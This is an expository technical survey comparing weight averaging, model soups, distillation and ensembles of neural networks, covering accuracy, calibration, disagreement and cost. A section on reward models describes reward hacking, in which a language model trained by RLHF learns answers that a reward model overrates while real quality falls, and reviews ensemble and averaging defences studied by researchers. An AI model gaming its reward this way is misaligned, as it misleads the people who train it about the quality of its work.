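The ranking of the methods depends on how the output layer is initialized. When it started from random weights, the ensemble of 20 runs had a mean accuracy of 67.1%, and the network made by averaging the weights of 20 runs had 66.8%. The averaged network trailed the ensemble most on TerraIncognita, 48.9% against 51.0%, because a few bad runs lowered its accuracy. Greedy selection excluded those runs and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

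Ramé and colleagues also list a deep ensemble of six networks, which averaged 66.8%. That score comes from earlier work with its own training procedure, so it gives only a rough estimate of the second gap, between an ensemble of similar copies and an ensemble of independent networks. The gap looks small, at least on this benchmark.

### Whether flatness explains the gains

Cha and co-workers had offered another explanation in 2021, that averaging the weights leads to flatter solutions. They proved that the error on a new domain is at most the sum of three terms: the distance between the training inputs and the new domain's inputs, the highest training loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights (which is low for a flat solution), and a term for the complexity of the network.

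Ramé and colleagues raise three objections. The first is that flatness and the shift appear in separate terms of the bound, so a flatter solution lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large or absent. The bound therefore cannot explain why averaging is especially useful under a shift.

The other two rely on sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that seeks flat solutions directly by lowering the highest loss near the current weights. On OfficeHome, SAM found solutions at least about as flat as averaging did, but they were less accurate on the artworks. Combining SAM with averaging gave the flattest solutions of all, and accuracy did not improve. The average accuracies over DomainBed, which Cha and co-workers had measured themselves, follow the same pattern:

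| Training method | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 66.9% |
| SAM | 64.5% | 65.5% |

Ramé and colleagues found that checkpoints from a SAM run were much less diverse than those from an ordinary run. In their account, SAM improves each network but leaves less variance for averaging to remove.

The evidence is good but not decisive. About two-thirds of the 1.4-point difference in the right-hand column comes from TerraIncognita alone, where SAM also did badly without averaging. When Ramé and colleagues averaged separate runs on OfficeHome's artworks, adding SAM lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points with 20 runs and 0.3 with 60.

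Someone defending the flatness explanation could reply that Ramé and colleagues measured flatness by the sum of the loss's curvatures over all the weights, which can differ between two networks that compute the same function. SAM's solutions may be flat by that measure but not in the sense that matters for new data. They could also argue that reducing variance can't be the whole explanation, since an ensemble reduces it just as much and yet did worse than the averaged network on OfficeHome. Ramé and colleagues leave that difference to later work and point to the formula in *Model soups*, in which the shape of the loss between the members determines which method does better. Buades and Lisani still describe flatness as the common intuition behind weight averaging.

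### Early and late checkpoints of a reasoning model

Language models often get several attempts at a problem, and a checker or a vote then picks the answer. Varied answers from a single network help here, which is different from diversity among the networks being averaged. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that fine-tuning on worked solutions reduces the variety of a network's answers, and that averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint restores it.

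If a model solves problem $x$ with probability $\rho_x$ on one try, the chance that at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds is

$$\text{Pass@}K(x) = 1 - (1-\rho_x)^K$$

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on mathematics for ten epochs. The chance of solving a problem in one try kept rising, while the chance of solving it at least once in four or 32 tries peaked early. The later checkpoints put most of their probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem, whether right or wrong. Suppose a test has two problems. An early checkpoint that solves each half the time scores 50% with one try per problem and 94% with four. A later checkpoint that always solves the first but solves the second only one time in ten scores 55% with one try and 67% with four.

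They summarize the trade-off in a bound on the average over all problems:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Pass@}K\big] \;\le\; 1 - \Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho_x]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\rho_x)\Big)^{K/2}$$

They call the mean failure rate "bias" and the spread of $\rho_x$ across problems "variance". Both words have different meanings in the decomposition by Ramé and colleagues, where variance is the scatter between training runs. In the example, fine-tuning lowers the mean failure rate from 0.50 to 0.45 but raises the spread from 0 to 0.20.

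Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of the first-epoch checkpoint and a later one in equal parts. With suitable proportions, the mixture did better than the last checkpoint on one try and better than the early one on many tries. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, also produced more varied answers, but it lowered accuracy on one try and never matched the mixture on many. When a majority vote or a separate scoring model chose among the attempts on MATH500, a set of competition problems, the mixture did 5 to 7% better than the last checkpoint.

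The mixture was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own attempts and earns a reward for correct answers. It reached higher accuracy with less data than the last checkpoint or an early one. A proof for a simplified case suggests why. When several strategies are equally good, unrestrained reinforcement learning ends up using just one of them, while adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps them in their original proportions. Training doesn't restore lost variety in either case, so the starting model has to supply it.

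The effect was milder in a larger test with Qwen2.5-7B, where the chance of succeeding within many tries rose more slowly but did not fall, and mixing still helped. Dang and colleagues note that the method may have limits at larger scale. They mainly compare it with single checkpoints and other ways of sampling. Comparing the mixture with an ensemble of the two checkpoints, or with half the attempts taken from each, would show whether it behaves like a combination of the two models or does something else.

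### Copies fine-tuned for different tasks

All the members of a soup learn the same task, but merging in language models often combines copies that learned different tasks. Write each copy as the pretrained weights plus a change, $w_0 + \tau_i$. If all $N$ copies learned one task, their changes share a useful part and differ by noise, so averaging keeps the useful part and shrinks the noise. If each copy learned its own task, the average includes only $\tau_i / N$ from copy $i$, which weakens what that copy learned.

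Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, compared these three methods on Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned ten experts, each on a cluster of related tasks, and measured the loss on 256 tasks without identifying the task each input came from. Ensembling the experts gave a lower loss than merging them, even though the loss stayed low on the lines between pairs of experts. Routing, which chooses a new mixture of weights for each input, did better than both. A single network trained to imitate the best ensemble kept much of the benefit and needed only one pass per input.

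This was not a pure test of weight averaging. The experts used LoRA, which stores the change to each weight matrix as a product $AB$ of two small matrices, and Lotfi and colleagues averaged the $A$s and the $B$s separately:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_i\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j B_j\Big) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} A_i B_j$$

With ten experts, averaging $A$ and $B$ separately shrinks each expert's own change, $A_i B_i$, to a hundredth of its strength and adds 90 products that pair one expert's $A$ with another's $B$. The toy network $a \cdot b \cdot x$ has the same problem. Averaging the products $A_i B_i$ would avoid it, and some of the ensemble's lead may come from averaging the factors separately.

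*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports the opposite result. It combined a general version of a decision-making model with four specialists. The averaged network kept 52% of the specialists' gains, while an ensemble that averaged the five models' probabilities kept only 26%, so the averaged network was clearly not standing in for that ensemble. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities kept 36% at best. Taking the answer of the most confident member kept 54%, about the same as the averaged network, but needed four or five times as much computation to run.

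Both methods did much worse than a single network fine-tuned on all the specialists' data together, which achieved 120% of the gains in one run and 116% in another. Anyone who still has the training data can do better than either kind of averaging.

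## What the averaged network gives up: diversity, calibration and disagreement

An averaged network can predict less well than a deep ensemble for two reasons. It may do worse than the ensemble of its own members (the averaging gap), and that ensemble may do worse than one whose members started from different random weights (the diversity gap). Members whose weights are close together usually make similar mistakes, so the conditions that shrink the averaging gap tend to widen the diversity gap.

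### Networks from one run resemble each other

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, asked why deep ensembles worked better than less computationally demanding methods that draw many networks from the neighbourhood of one solution. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from several random starts, saved checkpoints during training, and counted how many images two networks labelled differently. Finished networks from different starts disagreed much more than checkpoints from the same run, which largely agreed. When they plotted the checkpoints so that those with similar predictions lay close together, each run formed its own cluster.

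They also made new networks from each finished one by stepping in random directions, applying dropout, or drawing weights from either of two kinds of bell-shaped distribution fitted to the run's recent weights. The new networks stayed in the cluster of the run they came from, even when their weights were far from the original network's.

Disagreement alone can be misleading, because a poor network disagrees with others by making many random mistakes. Fort and colleagues therefore divided the share of images on which a network disagreed with the original solution by the network's own error rate. A network that is 90% accurate and disagrees on 8% of images scores 0.8, while one that is 80% accurate and disagrees on 12% scores 0.6. Independently trained networks combined accuracy and diversity better than any of the four methods, and their advantage grew with harder tasks and more powerful networks.

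Lion and colleagues point out that all four methods started from a fully trained network. Networks that separate early in training, but late enough to share a basin, can become more different from one another.

### How good a single basin can be

Lion and colleagues measured how much accuracy an ensemble loses when all its members must share a basin. They built such ensembles of five 20-layer classifiers in two ways. One used checkpoints from a single long run, saved at intervals as long as a full training run. The other trained one network briefly, for 40 of 190 epochs on CIFAR-100, and then continued from that checkpoint in five runs with different data orders. These are the accuracies in %, all for ensembles that average predictions except in the first column:

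| Images | Average independent network | Checkpoints of one run | Runs split after a shared start | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.01 | 94.00 | 94.17 | 94.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.44 | 74.95 | 75.92 | 78.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.36 | 58.36 | 59.83 | 62.85 |

On CIFAR-100, the diversity gap was 3.2 points for the checkpoints and 2.2 for the split runs. On CIFAR-10 it was at most 0.4 points. Splitting the runs later made their predictions more alike.

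The same experiment gives a rough figure for the averaging gap. The split runs on CIFAR-100 had a mean accuracy of 73.53%, and random mixtures of their weights were on average 0.86 points better, or about 74.4%. An ensemble of the split runs reached 75.92%, so the averaging gap was about 1.5 points, in addition to the diversity gap of 2.2. The 1.5-point figure is likely an overestimate, because an equal average would probably do better than these unequal mixtures.

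### Distilling other basins into one

A basin may contain no set of networks as good as a deep ensemble, or it may contain such a set that ordinary training doesn't find. Lion and colleagues used distillation to distinguish these possibilities. Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher.

They first trained a deep ensemble. Every student then started from the same early checkpoint of the ensemble's first network, so that all the students would end up in its basin, and each imitated a different member. Student $j$ minimized

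$$(1-\beta)\,\tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_j^{(\tau)},\, p^{(\tau)}\big) \;-\; \beta \log p_y$$

Here $p_j^{(\tau)}$ and $p^{(\tau)}$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities after dividing their logits by $\tau$, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $p_y$ is the student's probability for the correct class without that division. Lion and colleagues set $\tau = 3$, which makes the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes easier to learn. For example, logits of 6, 3 and 0 normally give probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, but 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 after division by 3. They set $\beta$, the share of ordinary training, to 0.2. Setting $\beta$ to 1 removes the teacher and gives the split runs described above.

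| Network | Images | Split runs | Distilled runs | Deep ensemble | Share of the diversity gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 94.17 | 94.46 | 94.43 | all |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 75.92 | 77.56 | 78.15 | 74% |
| ResNet-20 | Tiny ImageNet | 59.83 | 62.61 | 62.85 | 92% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 84.28 | 84.55 | 85.10 | 33% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 57.81 | 58.70 | 59.88 | 43% |
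| Vision transformer | Tiny ImageNet | 39.50 | 42.31 | 44.05 | 62% |

The distilled ResNets still shared a basin, and their ensemble was about as robust to corrupted images as a deep ensemble. A single basin can therefore contain networks whose ensemble is nearly as good as a deep ensemble. The method saves no training, however, because it distills these networks from a deep ensemble that must be trained first.

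Distillation often improves a student regardless of the teacher, which could also explain the gain. To test this, Lion and colleagues trained an ordinary deep ensemble with the same distillation loss. On CIFAR-100 its members' accuracy rose from 73.44% to 75.20%, but the ensemble's rose only from 78.15% to 78.42%. They concluded that the single-basin ensemble had gained from information distilled from the other basins, and that one basin holds enough diversity to compete with a deep ensemble.

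The second conclusion needs some qualification. On CIFAR-100, the single-basin ensemble beat its average member by 2.4 points before distillation and 2.2 points after, while the deep ensemble beat its own average member by 4.7 points. Distillation improved the single-basin ensemble's members but did not make them complement each other more.

Distillation closed the diversity gap but did not produce an averaged network that could replace the deep ensemble. Random mixtures of the distilled weights reached about 75.7% on CIFAR-100, up from 74.4% without distillation, but the gap between them and the ensemble of the same members grew from about 1.5 points to 1.8. On Tiny ImageNet, that gap grew from about 3.3 points to 5.3.

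Lion and colleagues did not test why vision transformers lagged. One possible reason is that students learn to imitate their teachers only on training images. A ResNet's design assumes that nearby pixels are related, whereas a vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns from the data how they relate. With fewer built-in assumptions, the transformer can fit its teacher's outputs in more ways, so it may differ more from its teacher on new images. Splitting too late is an unlikely cause, because on the two harder datasets the transformers split after a smaller share of training than the ResNets did.

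### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted class, matches how often it is right. Of the images it labels with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts the predictions into groups by confidence and compares the two numbers in each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

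where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in group $b$. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have a mean confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and the other 40 have a confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 65%. The error is then 0.05. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result depends on how one draws the groups.

Averaging probabilities tends to correct overconfidence. If there are only two classes and one member gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 while another gives "dog" 0.9, their ensemble gives each class 0.5. The ensemble's confidence can never exceed the mean of its members' confidences, and its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. If the members are already well calibrated or underconfident, averaging doesn't improve their calibration, and the ensemble may be underconfident.

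*Model soups* compared the calibration of an ensemble and a weight-averaged network, or soup, made from the same 20 fine-tuned copies of one network. The copies differed only in their random seed, because training settings can also affect calibration. The ensemble improved calibration and the soup did not. The soup's probabilities must therefore have differed from the ensemble's, a difference that may not show up in accuracy.

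Part of the loss is easy to repair with temperature scaling, which corrects the confidence by dividing all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2021 finding by Rahaman and Thiery that deep ensembles lose some of their advantage once their members are properly calibrated. They also note that many modern networks are better calibrated without correction than the older ones that prompted much of this research. A soup's poor calibration on familiar data is therefore a weak reason to use an ensemble instead.

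The repair is less reliable on unfamiliar data, where a tuned network can still make wrong predictions with high confidence. Keeping several networks from one run helps only partly. SWAG, a 2019 extension of stochastic weight averaging, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the weights late in training, then averages the predictions of several networks drawn from it. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, SWAG is well calibrated on familiar data but limited in its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs, because all its networks come from one basin. Combining SWAG from several independent runs closes much of the gap with a deep ensemble.

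### Disagreement as a warning

An ensemble also shows how much its members disagree, which can't be recovered from their average prediction. Suppose ten members each give "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 0.5 for a blurred photograph. For another picture, five members give "cat" 0.99 and five give "dog" 0.99. The ensemble's prediction is 0.5 for each class in both cases, but the blurred photograph is ambiguous to every member, while the members disagree about the other picture because their training data didn't lead them to classify it consistently.

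A standard way to separate these cases uses the entropy $H$, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i)$$

Both pictures have $H(\bar p) = 0.69$. The members' own entropies average 0.69 for the blurred photograph, so the difference is zero. They average 0.06 for the other picture, so the difference is 0.64. A large difference is a reason to refuse to answer or to ask a person. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the division between ambiguity in the data and ignorance in the model is partly a convention, since it changes with the type of model.

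An averaged network has one set of weights and gives one prediction, so disagreement between members is always zero for it. Keeping the separate members makes disagreement measurable again, but members from one basin tend to agree even when they are all wrong, so their disagreement understates the uncertainty. Other methods that make members share weights have the same weakness. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a 2026 study by Zamyatin and co-workers of BatchEnsemble, which gives each member its own small set of scaling factors on top of shared weights. The members made nearly identical predictions and were poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

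A single network can also detect unfamiliar inputs without comparing ensemble members. SNGP, for example, constrains the layers so that inputs far from the training data stay far away in the network's internal representations, and its last layer becomes less certain as that distance grows. Gillis and Trappenberg rate it as equal to deep ensembles in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, with close to the computation of a single network. But averaging the weights of ordinary members does not provide this ability, because a network has to be designed and trained for it.

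### Reward models that disagree

Disagreement is useful in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the reward model's loss is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The language model then trains to produce high-scoring answers. If it trains for long enough, it produces answers that the reward model overrates, and quality falls while the score keeps rising. This is called reward hacking or overoptimization.

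In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and combined their scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ in three ways:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalty}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

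Suppose five reward models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all five score another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, but only because of the 7, which may be a mistake. The second answer ranks higher by lowest score, 2.5 to 2. It also ranks higher under the variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$, by 2.5 to 1, because the first answer's scores have a variance of 4.

Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment and had it label the training comparisons. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human inconsistency. They first used the trained reward models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final quality by about 30% with clean labels and by about 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, using the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimization,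 but using the lowest score or the penalty did not.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting language model. Without an ensemble, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

An averaged reward model can stand in only for the mean, the one rule of the three that ignores disagreement, so caution cannot be a reason to use it.

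### Averaging the weights of reward models

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) make that case in *WARM*. They fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained language model, with slightly different settings and data orders, and averaged the weights. To make the models more diverse, they started some from different checkpoints of the earlier fine-tuning. The models learned to score summaries of online posts from preferences supplied by a larger language model.

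An averaged pair of reward models and an ensemble of the same pair had closely matching accuracy on summaries from other language models, which were unseen in training. The researchers then flipped 25% of the training labels. The averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble did, and it was slightly worse on the correctly labelled training examples. The researchers call it "far better" on the unseen summaries, where it was more accurate, but all the accuracies in that comparison were within one percentage point of each other.

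Their explanation is that averaging weights suppresses features that only some runs learn. To use a feature of the input, a network must detect it in its earlier layers and give it weight in its last layer. In the toy network $a \cdot b \cdot x$, $a$ represents detection and $b$ represents use. Suppose a run learns the feature with probability $p$ and ends at $(a, b) = (1, 1)$, and otherwise ends at $(0, 0)$. With many runs, the ensemble computes $p\,x$, while the averaged network is at $(p, p)$ and computes $p^2 x$.

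If 90% of runs learn one feature and 10% learn another, the features have strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 in the ensemble, a ratio of 9 to 1. In the averaged network, the strengths are 0.81 and 0.01, a ratio of 81 to 1. Memorized labels differ from run to run, so averaging would weaken them most. The effect is smaller with few runs. With two, the expected strengths are 0.855 and 0.055, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

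On this account, the averaged network does better than the ensemble because their predictions differ, whereas the Taylor argument explains why their predictions are similar. The proof assumes that features are unrelated and that each run learns a feature completely or not at all, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that it is the main effect in real reward models. The same mechanism would also weaken a useful feature that only a few runs learn.

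The main test used the reward models to train language models. The one trained with an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. Averaging ten reward models delayed the fall in quality but did not raise peak quality, perhaps because the last four were less accurate. An average of two also did better than an ensemble of two.

That was the only ensemble tested, because larger ones needed too much computation, and it used the mean. The test therefore doesn't show how averaged reward models compare with a larger ensemble, or with one that penalizes disagreement. The model that judged the 79.4% result also supplied the training preferences, so the result doesn't measure human approval directly.

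Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not show when reward models disagree and cannot combine ones of different designs. It also keeps any bias that the runs share. If every reward model prefers longer summaries, their average will too, and the members of an ensemble would not disagree about it either. On the lack of a disagreement signal, Ramé and colleagues cite 2023 work by Eisenstein and co-workers, in which simply averaging scores often did about as well as rules that account for uncertainty.

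### Later comparisons

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, provide an indirect comparison that includes the cautious rules. They trained Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, with their own method against reward hacking and with each of the older ones. GPT-4 then judged pairs of answers. The table shows how often the new method won against each older one, so a lower number means a stronger opponent:

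| Prompts | Mean of ensemble | Lowest score | Disagreement penalty | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 64% | 48% | 59% | 56% |
| Harmlessness | 66% | 63% | 64% | 57% |
| General instructions | 57% | 45% | 49% | 53% |
| Summaries | 52% | 56% | 40% | 43% |

Averaged weights did better than the mean of an ensemble on all four sets of prompts, as Ramé and colleagues would predict. They did better than each of the two cautious rules on two sets and worse on the other two. Averaging weights may provide much of the protection that the cautious rules do, but the rankings are rough because they rely on comparisons with a third method, and the results differ greatly between sets.

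Other later results are less informative about the comparison. The new reward model in *PIRA* (2025) generally beat averaged weights, but the average combined three checkpoints from successive training epochs, which are probably less diverse than models from separate runs. In *BaseReward* (2025), adding a more diverse member to an ensemble of reward models raised its average score on text from 80.7 to 82.7.

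Several groups have instead tried to keep the disagreement signal without a full ensemble. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate the uncertainty of an already trained reward model, and *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) builds the estimate into the model. Full ensembles are still used for comparison, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trains five reward models and uses both their mean and the disagreement penalty as baselines.

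*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains one reward model part of the way and then attaches nine more output layers to it, so that a single network gives ten scores. It finds that disagreement among the scores reflects real differences in the preferences the output layers learned. This design keeps some of the signal that averaging discards. But the ten scores all depend on the same earlier layers, so an error there affects every score and may not show up as disagreement.

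## Storage, evaluation and training costs compared

An ensemble must store and run every member to preserve their disagreement. Averaging the members' weights removes most of that storage and computation once the system is in use, but training the members still takes as much computation as it does for an ensemble.

### Five methods side by side

The table gives costs for $k$ members of equal size. A copy is one full set of weights, and a pass is one run of one network on one input.

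| Method | Training | Copies on disk during construction | Copies in memory when deployed | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | $k$ runs from scratch | $k$ | $k$ | $k$ |
| Ensemble of checkpoints from one run | 1 run | $k$ | $k$ | $k$ |
| Average of checkpoints from one run | 1 run | 2 with a running mean, otherwise $k$ | 1 | 1 |
| Model soup | $k$ fine-tuning runs | $k$ | 1 | 1 |
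| Distilled ensemble | $k$ runs, plus one for the student | $k + 1$ | 1 | 1 |

A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes 140 GB. An ensemble of eight such models takes 1,120 GB and eight forward passes for every token it produces, while their average takes 140 GB and one pass. On processors with 80 GB of memory each, the weights alone would fill 14 processors for the ensemble and fit on two for the average. If speed doesn't matter, an operator can load the members one after another on the same two processors, which saves memory but still takes eight passes per token.

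*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) reports that the leading openly available models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, so a single copy can take up terabytes of storage.

If the eight members come from separate runs, all eight runs are still needed, and their weights occupy 1,120 GB of disk until the members are chosen. Averaging checkpoints from one run requires no extra runs, and keeping a running mean removes the need to save the checkpoints. The running mean takes one additional copy of the weights, or 140 GB in the example. For image classifiers, Izmailov and colleagues estimated that this raises memory use during training by only about 10%, because the signals inside the network take up far more memory than its weights. Their method updates the mean at most once per epoch, so for a larger model it can be kept in ordinary memory or on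 disk between updates. It is safer to store the mean at 4 bytes per weight, since rounding to 2 bytes can erase small corrections.

The drawback of a running mean is that a bad checkpoint, say the third of eight, cannot be subtracted later unless it was saved. A uniform soup can also be computed as a running mean, by adding each run as it finishes, with the same drawback.

Storage matters much less when the members are LoRA adapters, the small matrix pairs that record a fine-tuned model's changes. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 has two matrices of 4,096 by 16, which together hold 0.8% as many numbers. At that ratio, eight adapters for the 70-billion-weight model would add about 9 GB to the 140 GB of shared weights. An ensemble of the eight would take little more space than their average but would still need eight forward passes.

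### The cost of choosing members

Choosing which members to combine takes less computation for an ensemble than for a soup. In *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*, Caruana et al. (2004) built ensembles from thousands of candidates by repeatedly adding the model that most improved the ensemble's score. This is practical because each candidate has to process the held-out data only once, after which testing a combination means averaging stored predictions. The routine documented in AutoML's *Weighted ensemble caruana* takes the models' predictions and the correct answers as input, not the models themselves.

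The held-out data for the 72 copies of CLIP in *Model soups* were about 25,000 images from a thousand classes. Storing the predictions at 4 bytes per logit would take about 100 MB per copy, or 7.2 GB for all 72.

Storing predictions is harder for language models, because they output a logit for each token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. The logits for a million held-out tokens would fill 400 GB per member. If the ensemble averages probabilities and is scored by cross-entropy loss, its loss on a token depends only on the probability each member gave to the correct token. Storing that one number per token is enough, and takes 4 MB per member.

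The individual models' stored predictions cannot show how an averaged network will behave, so greedy souping has to run every candidate average on the held-out data. *Learning Scalable Model Soup on a Single GPU* (2024) counts two evaluations per model, one to rank it and one to test its addition to the soup. With 72 models, that makes 143 passes over the data, against 72 for a greedy ensemble. On 25,000 images, the extra 71 passes mean running a network on a single image about 1.8 million more times. Once deployed, an ensemble of five needs four more runs per image than a soup, so the soup offsets its extra evaluation after about 450,000 images.

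Ranking accounts for half of the evaluations but may do little for accuracy. When Wortsman and colleagues added the CLIP copies in random order instead, the greedy soup's accuracy fell from 81.03% to 80.79% on ImageNet and rose from 50.75% to 51.30% on the shifted images.

Building a basic learned soup requires holding every copy in memory at once, which takes 1,120 GB in the example. *Learning Scalable Model Soup on a Single GPU* cut the memory by a factor of 13 and the construction time by a factor of 9.5, partly by updating the shares in small groups.

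*A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that selection also wastes the effort spent on models that get little or no weight in the final combination. The greedy soup of CLIP models left out 67 of the 72 trained copies. Training those copies is extra work for souping only if the developer would not have run the search for good training settings anyway.

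### Distillation, the main rival

Distillation also produces a network that needs one pass per input. It works with any ensemble members, including networks with different random starts or designs, but it requires another training run.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues (2025) distilled eight language models, each with 300 million weights, into one student of the same size. They sampled text from the trained models without a prompt, then trained the student from scratch on one part original text to nine parts generated text. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single network and matched the loss of an ensemble of four.

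The token counts below follow from the training settings in the paper. They leave out the computation needed to generate the text, about 10 billion tokens for each student.

| Predictor | Tokens processed in training | Validation loss | Passes per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 3.3 billion | 3.57 | 1 |
| Student of one network | 20 billion | 3.43 | 1 |
| Student of eight networks | 87 billion | 3.36 | 1 |
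| Ensemble of eight | 54 billion | 3.32 | 8 |

In the second row, a student that learned from just one network of its own size improved the loss by 0.14, two-thirds of the 0.21 gained by the student that learned from eight. Much of the benefit behind the 83% therefore comes from the extra training on generated text, not from the ensemble. The benefit also depends on which text the student trains on. In a separate test, students trained only on text generated by a single teacher had a higher loss than the teacher, 4.07 against 3.71, but mixing in the original text lowered their loss to 3.44.

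Distillation takes less computation than it seems to, because students learned better from text that members generated individually than from text generated by the whole ensemble. Each token therefore needed one pass instead of eight.

Weight averaging was no alternative for these networks, because they came from different random starts. *Model soups* has a direct comparison on networks that can be averaged. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of CLIP with weak, medium and strong image distortion and combined them in several ways. These are the accuracies at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$:

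| Predictor | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the three copies | 79.08% | 43.75% |
| Student, undistorted images | 78.59% | 43.45% |
| Student, distorted images | 79.79% | 45.63% |
| Average of the three copies | 80.24% | 47.97% |
| Ensemble of the three copies | 80.19% | 46.33% |

One can store the teachers' predictions on undistorted images and reuse them in every epoch, but the student trained this way did worse than the best teacher. Random distortions make every training image new, so all three teachers have to run at every step, which Wortsman and colleagues judged to take about as much compute as training the teachers. The averaged network was still more accurate than the student trained with distortions. At a lower learning rate, its lead shrank to 0.2 points on ImageNet but stayed above 2 points on the shifted images.

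Distillation is more attractive when the members are harder to average or the ensemble is larger. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* studies models that write out their reasoning step by step and combines them by majority vote. In its theory, the number of members grows with the length of the reasoning. It proves that a single student, trained on the ensemble's answers to new, unlabeled prompts, has an error bound that shrinks at the same rate as the ensemble's. The proof assumes that training finds the student that best fits those answers.

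The teacher can also be a single larger model. Developers of small language models now commonly distill from one during pretraining, according to *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026). A developer with access to such a model may get a better student from it than from an ensemble of small models.

Averaging takes minutes and needs no training data, so it makes sense to try it first and distill only if the averaged network performs much worse than the ensemble.

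### Ensembles of a few averaged networks

Weight averaging and ensembling can be combined, using a number of passes between one and $k$. In *Ensemble of Averages*, Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2022) kept a running mean of the weights in each of six fine-tuning runs, including every step after an early starting point, and then averaged the logits of the six resulting networks.

They tested the method on DomainBed with three pretrained networks. The numbers are average accuracies over its five image collections:

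| Predictor | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-50 | RegNetY-16GF | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 64.0% | 67.7% | 70.6% | 1 |
| Average within one run | 66.5% | 71.6% | 75.6% | 1 |
| Ensemble of six networks | 66.8% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 6 |
| Ensemble of six averages | 68.0% | 72.7% | 76.6% | 6 |

Averaging weights within a run improved results about as much as an ensemble of six networks, and more for the two networks with more pretraining data. Combining the two methods added 1.0 to 1.5 points over the averaged network alone. Whether that gain justifies six times the computation depends on the application, but anyone already running an ensemble can use the running mean of each member's weights with almost no extra computation.

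The average of 60 separate runs by Ramé and colleagues also reached 68.0% with a ResNet-50. It took ten times as many training runs as the ensemble by Arpit and colleagues, but it needs only one pass in use, a sixth of the computation. The training procedures differed, so the match in accuracy is rough. Arpit and colleagues did not test an average of their own six runs, which would have been the natural comparison.

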